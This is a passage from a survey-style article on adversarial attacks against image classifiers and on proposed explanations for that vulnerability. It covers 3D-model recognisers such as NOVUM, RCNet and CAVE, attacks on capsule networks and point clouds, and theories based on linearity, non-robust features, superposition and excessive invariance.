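The shapes fool the network less often as the range of viewpoints widens, and more often when more views are used to design them. Even the widest range is only a sixth of a full turn, far less than the turtle covers. But some of the shortfall comes from using too few views, and an attacker with more computing time could use more.

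These attacks depend on an explicit 3D model of the object, which the attacker has and the classifier doesn't, and on how accurately the attacker's renderer predicts what the camera will see. In *Messing Up 3D Virtual Environments*, Meloni, Tiezzi and colleagues (2021) altered the surfaces of ten objects using a simple renderer and 60 views of each. In that renderer, the classifiers lost on average between 89% and 99% of their original accuracy, depending on the network and the size of the alteration. When the same objects were shown in a more realistic game engine, the classifiers lost only 31% to 64%.

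Green, Ergezer and Zeybey (2024), in *Targeted View-Invariant Adversarial Perturbations for 3D Object Recognition*, avoided 3D models by adding one fixed pattern of pixel changes to pictures taken from different viewpoints. The pattern stays in the same place in the picture when the object turns, like a mark on the camera lens, so it doesn't correspond to any change in the object. They used half of 1,210 rendered pictures of 121 objects to design the patterns and the other half to test them. At the weakest setting, the network gave the attacker's label an average probability of 0.73 on the design pictures but only 0.09 on the test pictures. With changes 20 times as large, the averages were 0.94 and 0.76. As with the faces, a small alteration could work on the pictures used to design it, but new pictures required a larger one.

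### Attacks with projected light

A projector can change an object's appearance without touching it. About 27 numbers are enough to approximate how distant lamps affect the appearance of a matte convex object, but a projector can send a different colour to each point. Even a 32-by-32 grid of coloured squares has 3,072 adjustable numbers. The projected pattern multiplies the surface's reflectance, so in a single picture it looks the same as paint, except that a projector can only add light. A classifier could therefore be invariant to all distant lighting and still be fooled by a projected pattern.

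Nichols and Jasper (2018), in *Projecting Trouble*, tried a simple version in which the program chose only the position and colour of one projected square. It photographed the scene after each attempt and kept the squares that worked best. The target was a small network trained on CIFAR-10. For a printed picture of a horse, the network's probability for "horse" fell from 98% to 22%. For a toy car, its probability for "automobile" fell from 89% to 43%, and it classified the car as "truck".

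A more careful test with ten toy figures suggests that the search contributed little. Light from the projector lowered the network's confidence in six of them, but plain white light often lowered it as much as an optimised square did. The probability of "airplane" fell from 1.00 to 0.15 under white light, 0.11 with a randomly placed square and 0.13 with an optimised one. None of these affected the car, bird, horse or ship. Plain white light from a projector is much like light from an ordinary lamp, so this is better evidence that the network lacked invariance to everyday lighting than that it was vulnerable to specially designed patterns. The test was also small, with one figure per class, and the camera was fixed, so it doesn't show whether the effect would last as the viewpoint changed.

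### What people see in the altered objects

An alteration that works from many views may have to contain something that really looks like the wrong object. Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can see the resemblance. They used 106 simulated objects made by Athalye and colleagues, such as an orange that the network labelled a power drill. People saw three views of each object with two labels, the network's and one taken at random from another object in the set, and guessed which label the network had given.

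Among the 368 people whose answers were analysed, 83% chose the machine's label more than half the time. For 78% of the objects, most people chose it. Guessing would have put both figures around 50%, so the alterations seem to contain visible traces of the wrong object.

People knew that the machine gave surprising answers, and they had only two labels to choose from, with photographs of each class to help, so their choices don't mean that they mistook an orange for a drill. Zhou and Firestone also used only objects that the network had mislabelled with over 95% confidence from at least three views, and these may have had unusually clear patterns.

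Zhou and Firestone conjecture that alterations which are visible, work under varied conditions and fool several networks will tend to resemble the class they are mistaken for. This fits Lu and colleagues' suspicion that large alterations work by presenting the network with a recognisable pattern. Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could see such a resemblance in tiny changes spread over every pixel, which a small rotation usually defeats. But for roughly a fifth of the 3D objects, people showed no preference for the machine's label, so visible resemblance can't fully explain even the attacks that survive a change of view.

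## Are recognisers with 3D models built in harder to fool?

A recogniser that compares a photograph with every picture its stored models can produce has a guarantee against small pixel changes. Recent recognisers with built-in 3D models compare learned features instead of pixels, which can make the guarantee too weak to be useful. Three of them, NOVUM, RCNet and CAVE, mostly handle hidden parts, corrupted images and unfamiliar poses better than ordinary networks. But their published tests don't include attacks on pixels.

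### The nearest-set guarantee

Suppose a recogniser represents each class by the set of all images that its 3D model can produce, in every pose and under every lighting. The recogniser measures the l2 distance from a photograph to the nearest image in each set and picks the class with the smallest distance, d₁. If d₂ is the smallest distance to any other class, no change to the photograph with an l2 norm smaller than (d₂ − d₁)/2 can alter the answer.

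The proof takes two lines. A change δ of size |δ| alters the photograph's distance to any one image, and therefore to any set of images, by at most |δ|. After the change,

distance to the chosen class ≤ d₁ + |δ|

distance to any other class ≥ d₂ − |δ|

and the first distance is still the smaller one if |δ| < (d₂ − d₁)/2.

In a colour photograph of a mug, 224 pixels square, the handle might cover 1% of the picture. If the mug model can reproduce the photograph exactly, d₁ = 0. The beaker model's closest match is the same picture without the handle, with an error of 0.5 in each of the roughly 1,505 colour values where the handle should be, so d₂ = 0.5 × √1,505 = 19.4. The guarantee then covers any change with an l2 size below 9.7. Shifting every colour value by 6 levels out of 255 has an l2 size of 9.1, so the answer would still be "mug". In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, pixel attacks fooled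 ordinary networks with a typical change of between one and two levels.

On the earlier problem of one white dot and one black dot, the guarantee is 0.71, the most any shift-invariant classifier can achieve. Here, an explicit model is fully invariant to shifts without the fragility that came from adding up all the pixels.

The guarantee depends on finding the nearest image. If the search over poses stops at a poor fit, the measured distance is too large and the proof no longer applies.

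The model also has to account for the whole picture. Suppose the mug stands in front of a patterned tablecloth that neither model includes, which causes a typical error of 0.2 over 80% of the picture. This adds the same amount to both squared distances, so d₁ becomes 69.4 and d₂ becomes 72.1. The recogniser still gets the answer right, but the guarantee falls from 9.7 to 1.3, which is less than one level per colour value.

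Classical alignment programs never had this guarantee, because they compared edges, and a tiny change in brightness can make an edge disappear.

### Recognising digits by reproducing them

Comparing pixels is practical for handwritten digits because their backgrounds are plain. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) describes a recogniser of this kind for MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. In place of a 3D model, it had a separate network for each digit, which learned to turn a short list of numbers into pictures of that digit in different handwriting. To classify an image, the program searched for the list that let each digit's network best reproduce it. It then chose the digit with the best result, after a penalty for unusual lists.

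Schott and colleagues derived a lower bound on the change needed to fool the system, and attacked it with many methods, including one designed for it. The system resisted some attacks, but how well depended on how the size of the changes was measured. It kept about 80% accuracy against l2 changes of up to 1.5, but only about 8% against l-infinity changes of up to 0.3. It helps explain the gap that the l-infinity limit allows much larger l2 changes, up to 8.4 if all 784 pixels change by 0.3. A second version, which first turned every pixel black or white, showed nearly the opposite pattern, with about 39% accuracy against the l2 changes and 77% against the l-infinity ones.

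This approach proved hard to extend to photographs. In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained similar classifiers that were robust on MNIST, but the robustness broke down completely on CIFAR-10. In *E-ABS*, Ju and Wagner (2020) also report that the original method fails on harder images, though their improved version did well on house numbers and traffic signs.

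Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues later defeated a closely related defence, which used generative models to classify images. It was one of thirteen published defences they got round in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). The designers had already tried attacks tailored to their defences, so a designer's own failed attacks are limited evidence of robustness.

### What learned features do to the guarantee

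To recognise a mug in a photograph, a system must ignore the tablecloth and the colour of the glaze. Recent systems therefore pass the photograph through a trained network and compare the resulting features with those stored on a 3D model.

The same proof works for features. If D₁ and D₂ are the two smallest distances between features, the answer is safe as long as the features move by less than (D₂ − D₁)/2. But an attacker changes pixels, and a small change to the pixels may move the features a long way. The largest factor by which the network can stretch the distance between two images is its Lipschitz constant, L. In terms of pixels, the guarantee is therefore only

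(D₂ − D₁) / (2L)

L can be very large because the layers' stretching factors multiply. If each of 50 layers can stretch distances by a factor of up to 1.2, the whole network could stretch them by up to 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100. With D₂ − D₁ = 10, this guarantees safety only against changes smaller than 0.00055, which is less than the 0.0039 change from moving one colour value by a single level.

This calculation gives an upper limit on the stretching, and the true constant may be much smaller. A weak guarantee also doesn't prove that an attack exists. But attacks on ordinary networks can greatly alter the features with a tiny pixel change, and the systems described next get their features from one such network, ResNet-50.

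### NOVUM: a box covered in features

*NOVUM* (Jesslen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives every object class a 3D box. About 1,100 Gaussians (small soft blobs) cover the box's surface, and each has a feature vector, a list of 128 numbers that describes the part of the object at that spot. The box only roughly matches the object's shape, and all cars share the same one.

Training needs photographs labelled with both the class and the pose, and works as follows:

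1. The ResNet-50 turns a photograph of 640 by 800 pixels into a grid of 80 by 100 feature vectors.
2. The program uses the known pose to work out where each visible Gaussian falls on the grid.
3. It adjusts the network so that the vector at that place resembles the Gaussian's vector. At the same time, it pushes the vector away from those of distant Gaussians on the same box, of other classes and of the background.
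4. It moves the Gaussian's own vector a tenth of the way towards the one found in the photograph.

After many photographs of cars, the Gaussian near the front left wheel should carry a vector that suits front left wheels in general.

To classify a new photograph, NOVUM gives each class y the score

S(y) = the sum over grid positions i of max( best match of fᵢ with y's Gaussians, best match of fᵢ with the background )

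where fᵢ is the vector at position i. All vectors have length 1, and the match between two of them is the cosine of the angle between them. The class with the highest score wins.

Suppose one position falls on a car's wheel, and its best matches are 0.9 with a car Gaussian, 0.6 with a bus Gaussian and 0.3 with the background. It adds 0.9 to the car's score and 0.6 to the bus's. If a position on the road matches the background best, at 0.8, it adds 0.8 to both scores and doesn't affect the comparison. The same happens where a dog hides part of the car, which helps explain why NOVUM recognises partly hidden objects well.

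The formula doesn't use the positions of the Gaussians on the box, so shuffling the 8,000 vectors on the grid would leave every class's score unchanged. The 3D geometry shapes the features during training, but when NOVUM classifies a photograph, it uses the box only after choosing the class, to estimate the pose. It does this by rendering the features from different angles and comparing them with the photograph.

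The test results show that NOVUM's recognition and pose estimation are quite separate. On photographs with unfamiliar poses, it named 88.1% of the objects correctly, but its estimated pose was within 30 degrees of the true one only 24.8% of the time. It must often have recognised an object while getting its orientation badly wrong, which an alignment program could hardly do.

NOVUM has its own guarantee in feature space. If no vector on the grid moves by more than η, no class's average score per position changes by more than η. The answer is therefore safe as long as η is less than half the gap between the top two averages. For example, if a car fills a quarter of the grid and "car" outscores "bus" by 0.3 at each of those positions, the average gap is 0.075 and the answer is safe for η below 0.0375. That limit corresponds to turning every vector by about two degrees. The smallest pixel change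 that could do this depends on the ResNet-50.

### RCNet: using the geometry at test time

The same research group also built RCNet, which does use the geometry to choose the class. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OOD-CV-v2*, include the full description as an appendix. Each class again has a box with about 1,100 feature vectors on its surface. RCNet classifies by render-and-compare: it renders each box from a trial pose and measures the error

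E = the sum over the object of |fᵢ − tᵢ|² + the sum over the background of |fᵢ − b|²

where tᵢ is the rendered vector at position i and b is a single vector that stands for the background. For each class, the program tries 144 starting poses, takes the best one and improves it by gradient descent. The class with the smallest remaining error wins.

This is the nearest-set rule applied to features. Each class's set contains all the feature grids that its box can produce, and √E is the distance to one of them. The guarantee divided by L therefore applies, as long as the search finds the best pose for every class. In tests of a faster version, the search failed to find a good solution for 19% of the images, but restarting from several random poses fixed most of these failures.

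The faster version has another weakness. It first runs an ordinary classification layer, and if that layer is at least 95% confident in a class, RCNet accepts the class without checking it against the other boxes. This shortcut cuts computation by three quarters on unobstructed photographs, but an attacker could bypass the 3D comparison by making the ordinary layer choose a wrong class with that much confidence.

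### CAVE: twenty concepts per class

*Interpretable 3D Neural Object Volumes for Robust Conceptual Reasoning* (Pham, Jesslen and colleagues, 2026) introduces CAVE, a system meant to let people follow NOVUM's decisions, which is difficult when each class has over 1,000 Gaussians. CAVE uses k-means clustering to sort the Gaussians' vectors into 20 groups per class, and replaces each group with its average, called a concept. One concept might correspond to the front of a motorbike. To score a class, CAVE finds the best match for each grid vector among the class's concepts and adds up the match scores, so it doesn't use the geometry to choose the class either.

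The program traces a concept's contribution to the score back to the pixels and projects those pixels onto a 3D model of the object, to show what the concept responds to. Pham and colleagues measured how consistently each concept lands on the same part in different photographs, on a scale from 0 to 1. CAVE averaged 0.40 on ordinary photographs, against 0.20 for the best rival designed to be interpretable. Its average fell to 0.24 under unusual conditions.

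CAVE also doesn't need people to label the poses in its training photographs, because it can use estimates from Orient-Anything, a separate program that predicts which way an object faces.

*Escaping Plato's Cave* (Pham, Schiele and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, compares how confident the two systems are. On ordinary photographs that they classified correctly, the average gap between the top two softmax scores (scores rescaled to add up to 1) was 0.010 for NOVUM and 0.715 for CAVE. According to the 2026 paper, NOVUM's "thin decision margin" makes it less robust.

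But this gap doesn't measure an image's distance to the decision boundary. With two classes whose raw scores differ by 0.02, the softmax gap is 0.01. Multiplying every score by 100 raises the gap to 0.76, but every image keeps the same label, so an attack needs the same pixel change as before. CAVE may have a larger pixel margin than NOVUM, but the softmax gap can't show it.

### Accuracy on difficult photographs

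The main tests used Pascal3D+, a set of photographs of 12 kinds of rigid object with known poses. One variant covers part of each object and its background with pasted-in pictures. Another applies 12 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and compression. A separate set, OOD-CV, has real photographs of ten kinds of object with an unusual pose, shape, texture, setting or weather. The percentages of correct answers were:

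| Network | Ordinary photographs | 20–40% hidden | 60–80% hidden | Corrupted | Unusual pose | All OOD-CV changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.3 | 93.8 | 45.2 | 78.7 | 61.2 | 51.4 |
| Swin-T | 99.4 | 93.6 | 46.2 | 78.9 | 71.4 | 64.2 |
| ConvNeXt | 99.4 | 95.3 | 50.9 | 85.6 | 61.2 | 56.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.3 | 94.7 | 49.4 | 87.6 | 67.3 | 59.0 |
| RCNet | 99.1 | 96.1 | 59.1 | 90.2 | 88.2 | 86.0 |
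| NOVUM | 99.5 | 97.2 | 59.2 | 91.3 | 88.1 | 85.2 |
| CAVE, with estimated poses | 99.0 | 94.8 | 52.7 | not tested | 72.8 | 80.3 |

The first four are ordinary networks. They also learned to predict the pose, so they had the same labels as NOVUM and RCNet. All seven do almost equally well on ordinary photographs, but NOVUM and RCNet do clearly better on the harder ones. They lead on corrupted images on average, though an ordinary network did better on some corruptions. With glass blur, for example, ViT-B/16 scored 78.1% and NOVUM 65.7%.

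The size of the lead on OOD-CV depends on which ordinary networks we compare against. Pham and colleagues tested five other interpretable classifiers that use a ResNet-50 but have no 3D model. Four of them scored between 70% and 74% on OOD-CV, far above the 51.4% in the table for a plain ResNet-50. In the same tests, NOVUM scored 81.3%, about four points below its original result, and CAVE scored 84.0% when trained with the true poses. The advantage of a built-in 3D model on OOD-CV may therefore be closer to 10 points than 34.

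Much of the benefit also comes from accurate pose labels. With estimated poses, CAVE scored 72.8% on unusual poses, little better than Swin-T's 71.4%. Averaged over the three levels of occlusion, it scored 76.8%, compared with 75.8% for ConvNeXt. However, ConvNeXt is a newer design than the ResNet-50 inside CAVE.

### Does the geometry cause the improvement?

Several comparisons suggest that an accurate 3D shape contributes little. When Jesslen and colleagues replaced NOVUM's boxes with spheres, its accuracy fell by no more than 0.4 points however much of the object was hidden, even though a sphere is a poor model of objects such as bicycles. When they instead used a single feature vector per class, accuracy fell from 99.5% to 93.2% on ordinary photographs and from 59.2% to 44.0% on the most heavily hidden objects. Tying many features to different parts of the object therefore seems to help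 much more than getting its shape right.

Choosing the class by geometry doesn't seem to help much either. RCNet, which does this, scores within about 1.5 points of NOVUM, which doesn't, in every column of the table. Jesslen and colleagues also tried a third design, based on an earlier pose-estimation system called NeMo, with a separate network for each class. It chose the class whose 3D model fit best. It scored 88.0% on ordinary photographs, but when parts were hidden it averaged 48.0%, compared with 72.3% for the plain ResNet-50. NeMo's networks weren't trained to tell classes apart, so their features were unsuitable for classification even with a good geometric comparison.

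If the benefit came mainly from handling viewpoint, it should be largest for unusual poses. NOVUM beat ResNet-50 by 27 points on unusual poses, 28 on shapes, 36 on weather, 40 on settings and 42 on textures. The pose gain was the smallest, although ResNet-50 also had the least room to improve there.

Tests of pose estimation, however, give no reason to expect a 3D model to resist pixel attacks. Zhao and colleagues compared NeMo with an ordinary ResNet-50 at estimating poses to within 30 degrees. NeMo was 12 points better on unusual poses and 8 points better on unusual shapes, but only about 1 point better on textures and less than that on settings and weather. On this task, the 3D model helped mainly with changes in geometry, whereas a pixel attack changes the picture's appearance and not the geometry.

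### No reported attack on pixels

The papers on NOVUM and RCNet report no tests against adversarial attacks. Pham and colleagues test CAVE's robustness only on partly hidden objects and the OOD-CV photographs. In this literature, "robust" means accurate on difficult photographs, not on images altered to fool the network using its gradients.

The RCNet tests also left out random noise, the ordinary corruption most similar to a pixel attack. The researchers considered this fairer because some of the newer ordinary networks reduce noise when they process their input. The NOVUM tests used the same 12 corruptions, so they left out noise too. Even good results with noise would have been weak evidence of resistance to attacks.

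### Related designs that researchers have attacked

Like NOVUM, capsule networks represent parts of an object, but they have no explicit 3D model. In Hinton and colleagues' tests, they resisted white-box attacks better than a convolutional network did.

Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021), in *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, attacked the votes inside capsule networks directly. In these networks, each part casts a vote for the whole object, and a step called routing repeatedly reweights the votes by how well they agree. Standard attacks follow gradients through the routing, which is slow, whereas the vote attack skips it. The vote attack needed less computation and succeeded more often, so part of capsule networks' earlier advantage probably came from testing them with poorly suited attacks. A modified version also evaded the defence that Qin and colleagues studied, which reconstructs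 the input from the predicted class and rejects images that it reconstructs poorly.

A second 2021 paper, *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network* by Gu, Tresp and Hu, tests robustness to rotated, stretched and overlapping digits, not to pixel attacks. The routing, and the matrices that turn a part's pose into a prediction for the whole, made capsule networks less robust. Convolutional networks given only the helpful features of the capsule design did better.

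Other networks take the object's 3D shape as input instead of working it out from a photograph. The shape may be a point cloud, which is a list of points on the object's surface, or a grid of small cubes called voxels. Xiang, Qi and Li (2019), in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, attacked PointNet, a widely used network for point clouds. They moved existing points very slightly, or added a few new ones, and made PointNet give a wrong label of their choice more than 99% of the time.

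Removing points can also fool networks that take 3D input. Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2019), in *Robustness of 3D Deep Learning in an Adversarial Setting*, tested networks that take point clouds or voxels. In the worst case, deleting at most 6.5% of the occupied input reduced accuracy to zero. Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, designed an object that, when placed on a car's roof, hid the car from laser-scanning detectors 80% of the time.

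An accurate description of the shape is therefore not enough to prevent attacks. But these networks, like image networks, learn a decision rule from examples instead of comparing the input with stored models. A nearest-set recogniser for point clouds would still have its guarantee, measured by how far the points move, so the attacks are not evidence against using explicit models in that way.

### The missing experiment

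A direct test would attack NOVUM, RCNet, CAVE and a plain ResNet-50, all trained on the same photographs with the same pose labels. The attacker would use PGD with many steps and restarts to make the highest-scoring wrong class score above the correct class. This attack would work unmodified on NOVUM and CAVE, because their scores have usable gradients almost everywhere.

Attacking RCNet would need more care because it searches for a pose. The attacker could find the best pose for each class, take one gradient step on the pixels with those poses fixed, and then search again. This works because a tiny change in the best pose has almost no effect on the error, so the attacker doesn't have to follow gradients through the search. Attacks without gradients would help reveal any gradient masking.

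The test should start with pixel changes well below one level out of 255, because ordinary networks often fall to zero accuracy at 4 levels. If every system scored zero, the test would show no difference between them.

Comparing NOVUM and RCNet would be the most informative, although their training methods differ slightly. If fooling RCNet took clearly larger changes than fooling NOVUM, the likely reason would be that RCNet uses the geometry to choose the class. If both beat the plain ResNet-50 by the same amount, the way they train their features would probably explain it. Testing NOVUM with one vector per class would help to check this, since that version has the same backbone but no 3D model. If all of them failed at about the same size of change, the weakness would probably be in the ResNet-50 they share.

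## What else could explain adversarial vulnerability?

Small pixel changes fool networks that classify scanned digits, which have no depth or changes in lighting, so missing 3D invariance can't be the only cause of adversarial vulnerability. Researchers have proposed many other causes. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) found no universally accepted explanation, and Gorton and Lewis still saw no consensus in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025).

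### Many small effects that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues blame near-linear behaviour in high dimensions. As in the earlier example of a linear score, an attacker who moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

Every extra pixel adds another term to the sum, although no pixel changes by more than before.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with logistic regression, which turns a single linear score into a probability. Their classifier distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Changing every pixel by 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%. Since this classifier has no hidden layers, depth isn't necessary for the vulnerability.

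Because random changes mostly cancel, training on them does little to protect a network against attacks. The deep network that had misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise, after training with random changes of the same size. Adversarial training lowered the figure to 17.9%.

But a long sum alone doesn't make a classifier fragile. Suppose the average 3 and the average 7 differ by 2a at every pixel, always in the direction that pixel's weight favours. The score of each average is then a × (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) from the decision boundary, so an attack needs an ε larger than a, however many pixels there are. The classifier is fragile only if it relies on pixels that differ little between the classes. According to the survey, Tanay and Griffin raised a similar objection and built linear classifiers that resist small changes.

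A tilted decision boundary could also explain adversarial vulnerability. Suppose one class always sits at (1, 0) and the other at (−1, 0). The rule "take the sign of x + 100y" classifies both correctly, but changing y by just over 0.01 can flip the answer. Because y is always 0 in the training data, reducing its weight would not improve the rule's accuracy on that data.

The evidence from deep networks is also mixed. Many networks are made of a huge number of linear pieces joined together. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the gradient-sign direction crosses more of these pieces than a random direction does, and concluded that the linear explanation rests on a false assumption. This finding is not decisive, because neighbouring pieces can have nearly the same slope. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) suggests that linearity alone may not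 explain the loss of accuracy. It found a stronger effect when linearity was combined with the usual requirement that a network's output probabilities sum to one.

If adversarial vulnerability comes mainly from many small effects adding up, viewpoint and lighting invariance should hardly help, since it covers only about 33 of the 150,528 directions in which an image can change.

### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

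Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argue in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that a classifier relies on pixels that differ very little between classes because, together, those pixels can be the best evidence available.

Their artificial problem, like the one Tramèr and Boneh used later, has one strong pixel and many weak ones. Its strong pixel matches the label only 95% of the time. If 10,000 weak pixels each average 0.03 times the label, with noise of standard deviation 1, the sign of their mean matches the label about 99.9% of the time. Shifting every weak pixel by 0.06 against the label makes that sign wrong about 99.9% of the time, while a shift of the same size would hardly affect the strong pixel.

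A classifier trained for accuracy will rely mainly on the weak pixels. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with at least 99% accuracy on this problem has at most 19% accuracy under such an attack. More training data can't raise this limit, which comes from the problem itself.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) looked for such patterns in real photographs. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still correlates after the worst permitted change to the image. Their main experiment tests whether a model can learn from only the features that are useful but not robust.

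They began with a photograph of, say, a dog, and altered it slightly so that an ordinary network called it a cat. They then labelled the altered picture "cat". After they had done this to the whole training set, nearly every label looked wrong to a person. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels. In one version they chose each new label at random. In the other, the new label depended on the old class, so that every dog became a "cat", for example. Accuracy on the unaltered photographs was:

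| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with new labels set by the old class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last row, the network got 43.7% of CIFAR-10 test images right, while guessing would give 10%. If it had learned from visible shapes, it would have called real dogs cats and got nearly every test image wrong. The slight alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also help to identify real cats.

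In the version with random labels, the alterations may also have changed some robust features slightly. Gabriel Goh found that a network could get a little accuracy from these changes. This is less of a concern when the old class determines the new label, because the robust features then point to the wrong answer.

Ilyas and colleagues also made a network more robust by changing only its training pictures. For each training photograph, they adjusted an unrelated picture until it produced nearly the same activations as the photograph in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. A new network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way had good accuracy and considerable robustness to small changes in its input. When they made the pictures using an ordinary network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

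This account also explains why an attack on one network often fools another, since both learn similar patterns from similar data. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures. The designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by attacks made for the original network. But Preetum Nakkiran made adversarial examples that don't transfer and that teach a new network nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept that fragile features are not the only possible cause.

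If fine patterns are the main cause of adversarial vulnerability, training on more viewpoints should help only a little. It would make a pattern less useful if the pattern identifies mugs only when seen from the side, but a pattern in the glaze that shows from every side would remain as useful and as easy to attack as before.

### Superposition

A network may also be vulnerable because it stores features in superposition, where a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. This works well when few features are active at once, because they seldom interfere.

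Suppose a network has only two neurons to store the evidence for four classes. The first neuron can hold the evidence for class 1 minus the evidence for class 3, and the second can hold the evidence for class 2 minus the evidence for class 4. If the evidence for the four classes is 0.6, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, the neurons hold 0.5 and 0.4, and the network correctly picks class 1. An attacker then raises the evidence for class 3 to 0.2 and lowers the evidence for class 4 to 0. The neurons now hold 0.4 and 0.5, so the network picks class 2, although class 1 still has the most evidence. This attack would fail if the network had four neurons, one for each class.

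Gorton and Lewis studied the effect in small networks that compress 100 numbers into 20 hidden units and then try to restore them. They controlled superposition by changing how many of the 100 numbers were zero. When most are zero, the network can store more features than it has units because the features rarely interfere with each other. Across 30 networks, vulnerability generally rose with superposition but dipped where features shared a unit in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition, so superposition and vulnerability seem to affect each other. One weakness is that changing the number of zeros also changed the test data, though Gorton and Lewis argue that this should have hidden the effect rather than created it.

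Gorton and Lewis could not control or directly measure superposition in a real network, so they fitted sparse autoencoders to versions of ResNet18 with different amounts of adversarial training. A sparse autoencoder approximates a network's activations using a few features at a time. The errors were smaller on the more robust networks, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. The activations might also be easier to approximate because robust networks discard more detail. They also found that PGD attacks activated 2.8 times as many features in the last stage as ordinary images did, as we would expect if attacks work through interference.

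Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) went further in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, published at a 2026 conference. Their main task, like the four-class example, is to identify the class with the most evidence. They could recompute the right answer after every attack, so they excluded changes that altered the true class.

For a small linear network, they calculated the most damaging change from the overlaps between its features. PGD found nearly the same changes, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97. When the network had as many hidden units as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. That network was just as linear as the others, so linearity alone was not enough to make a network vulnerable. However, a network with enough units can learn an exact linear solution to this problem, and there may be no such solution for photographs.

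The overlaps also affected whether attacks transferred between networks. When the inputs were unrelated, networks with different random starting weights arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations between the inputs made the networks arrange their features in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on photographs, with a narrow layer just before the output. They measured how well the overlaps between classes in that layer predicted an attack's side effects, such as a lower score for "horse" when the attack makes the network label a truck as a car. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with two units in the narrow layer and 0.16 with ten. Attacks still succeeded with ten units, one for each class, so overlap in that layer can't be the whole cause. Earlier layers may have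 had overlaps that they did not measure. The two-unit network also classified ordinary images poorly, with 58.7% accuracy compared with 89.3% for the ten-unit network. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

It isn't clear whether 3D invariance would reduce the overlap between features. A network that didn't need separate features for the front and side of a mug might have room to store its remaining features with less overlap. But an equivariant network also has to store the pose, which takes up room.

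### Changing the object without changing the answer

All these accounts concern networks that are too sensitive to irrelevant changes, but networks can also miss changes that matter. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* with a network whose every step they could reverse.

An ordinary classifier discards information. A reversible one turns a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit into 784 outputs, from which it can recover the image exactly. Ten of the outputs are the class scores, and the other 774 don't affect the classification. Jacobsen and colleagues combined the class scores from one image with the other 774 outputs from a second image, then ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second but had the same class scores as the first. This way, they could give almost any image the scores of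 any class.

The method also worked on ImageNet, where all 1,000 class scores stayed the same. The reversible network had an error rate of 29.5% there, about the same as ResNet18, a standard classifier. For ResNet152, which can't run backwards, a gradient-based search found pictures whose scores matched approximately instead of exactly.

We would expect many images to share the same 1,000 scores, because an image contains far more than 1,000 numbers, but it is surprising that these images include recognisable pictures of other classes. The changes were usually large, so we can learn little from the experiment about tiny perturbations. But we can describe the same mistake as giving the same answer for different objects, if we compare the new picture with the first image, or as giving different answers for the same object, if we compare it with the second.

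Jacobsen and colleagues attribute adversarial vulnerability partly to the standard training loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using all the relevant evidence. They showed this by adding one white pixel to each training digit, whose position gave away the class. A ResNet made no errors with the pixel present, but its error rate rose to 73.8% when they removed it, although the digits were as clear as before.

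They then trained a second classifier to read the class from the ignored outputs, and trained the main network to prevent this. This forced the class information into the outputs the main network uses. In the same test, the reversible network's error rate fell from 57.1% to 34.7%. Swapping the ignored outputs now changed a digit's style but not which digit it was.

### When pixel robustness goes too far

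A classifier that labels every image a mug is perfectly robust to pixel changes and perfectly invariant to viewpoint and lighting. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) uses this kind of constant classifier to show that we need to measure sensitivity and invariance separately. A network can be both too sensitive and too invariant, for example if it multiplies its first input by 100 and ignores its second.

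Limiting pixel changes by size makes it hard to avoid both faults. In the earlier example, removing a mug's handle changed the picture by an l2 size of 19.4. Brightening all 150,528 colour values by 0.1 is a change of size 38.8, but the picture still shows a mug. A classifier that keeps the same label under every change up to size 25 must still label the picture "mug" after the handle is removed, yet its label may change when the picture is brightened. No single limit gets both cases right. A model of lighting can get both right because it allows large changes in brightness without allowing the handle to disappear.

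Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested the problem on handwritten digits. For each digit, their program found the most similar training image of another class, after small rotations and shifts, and altered the digit to resemble it. One of the researchers also altered some digits by hand. They then asked 40 people to label 100 images each, half of them unaltered. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of people agreed on the same new label:

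| Alteration | Share that changed the label people gave |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
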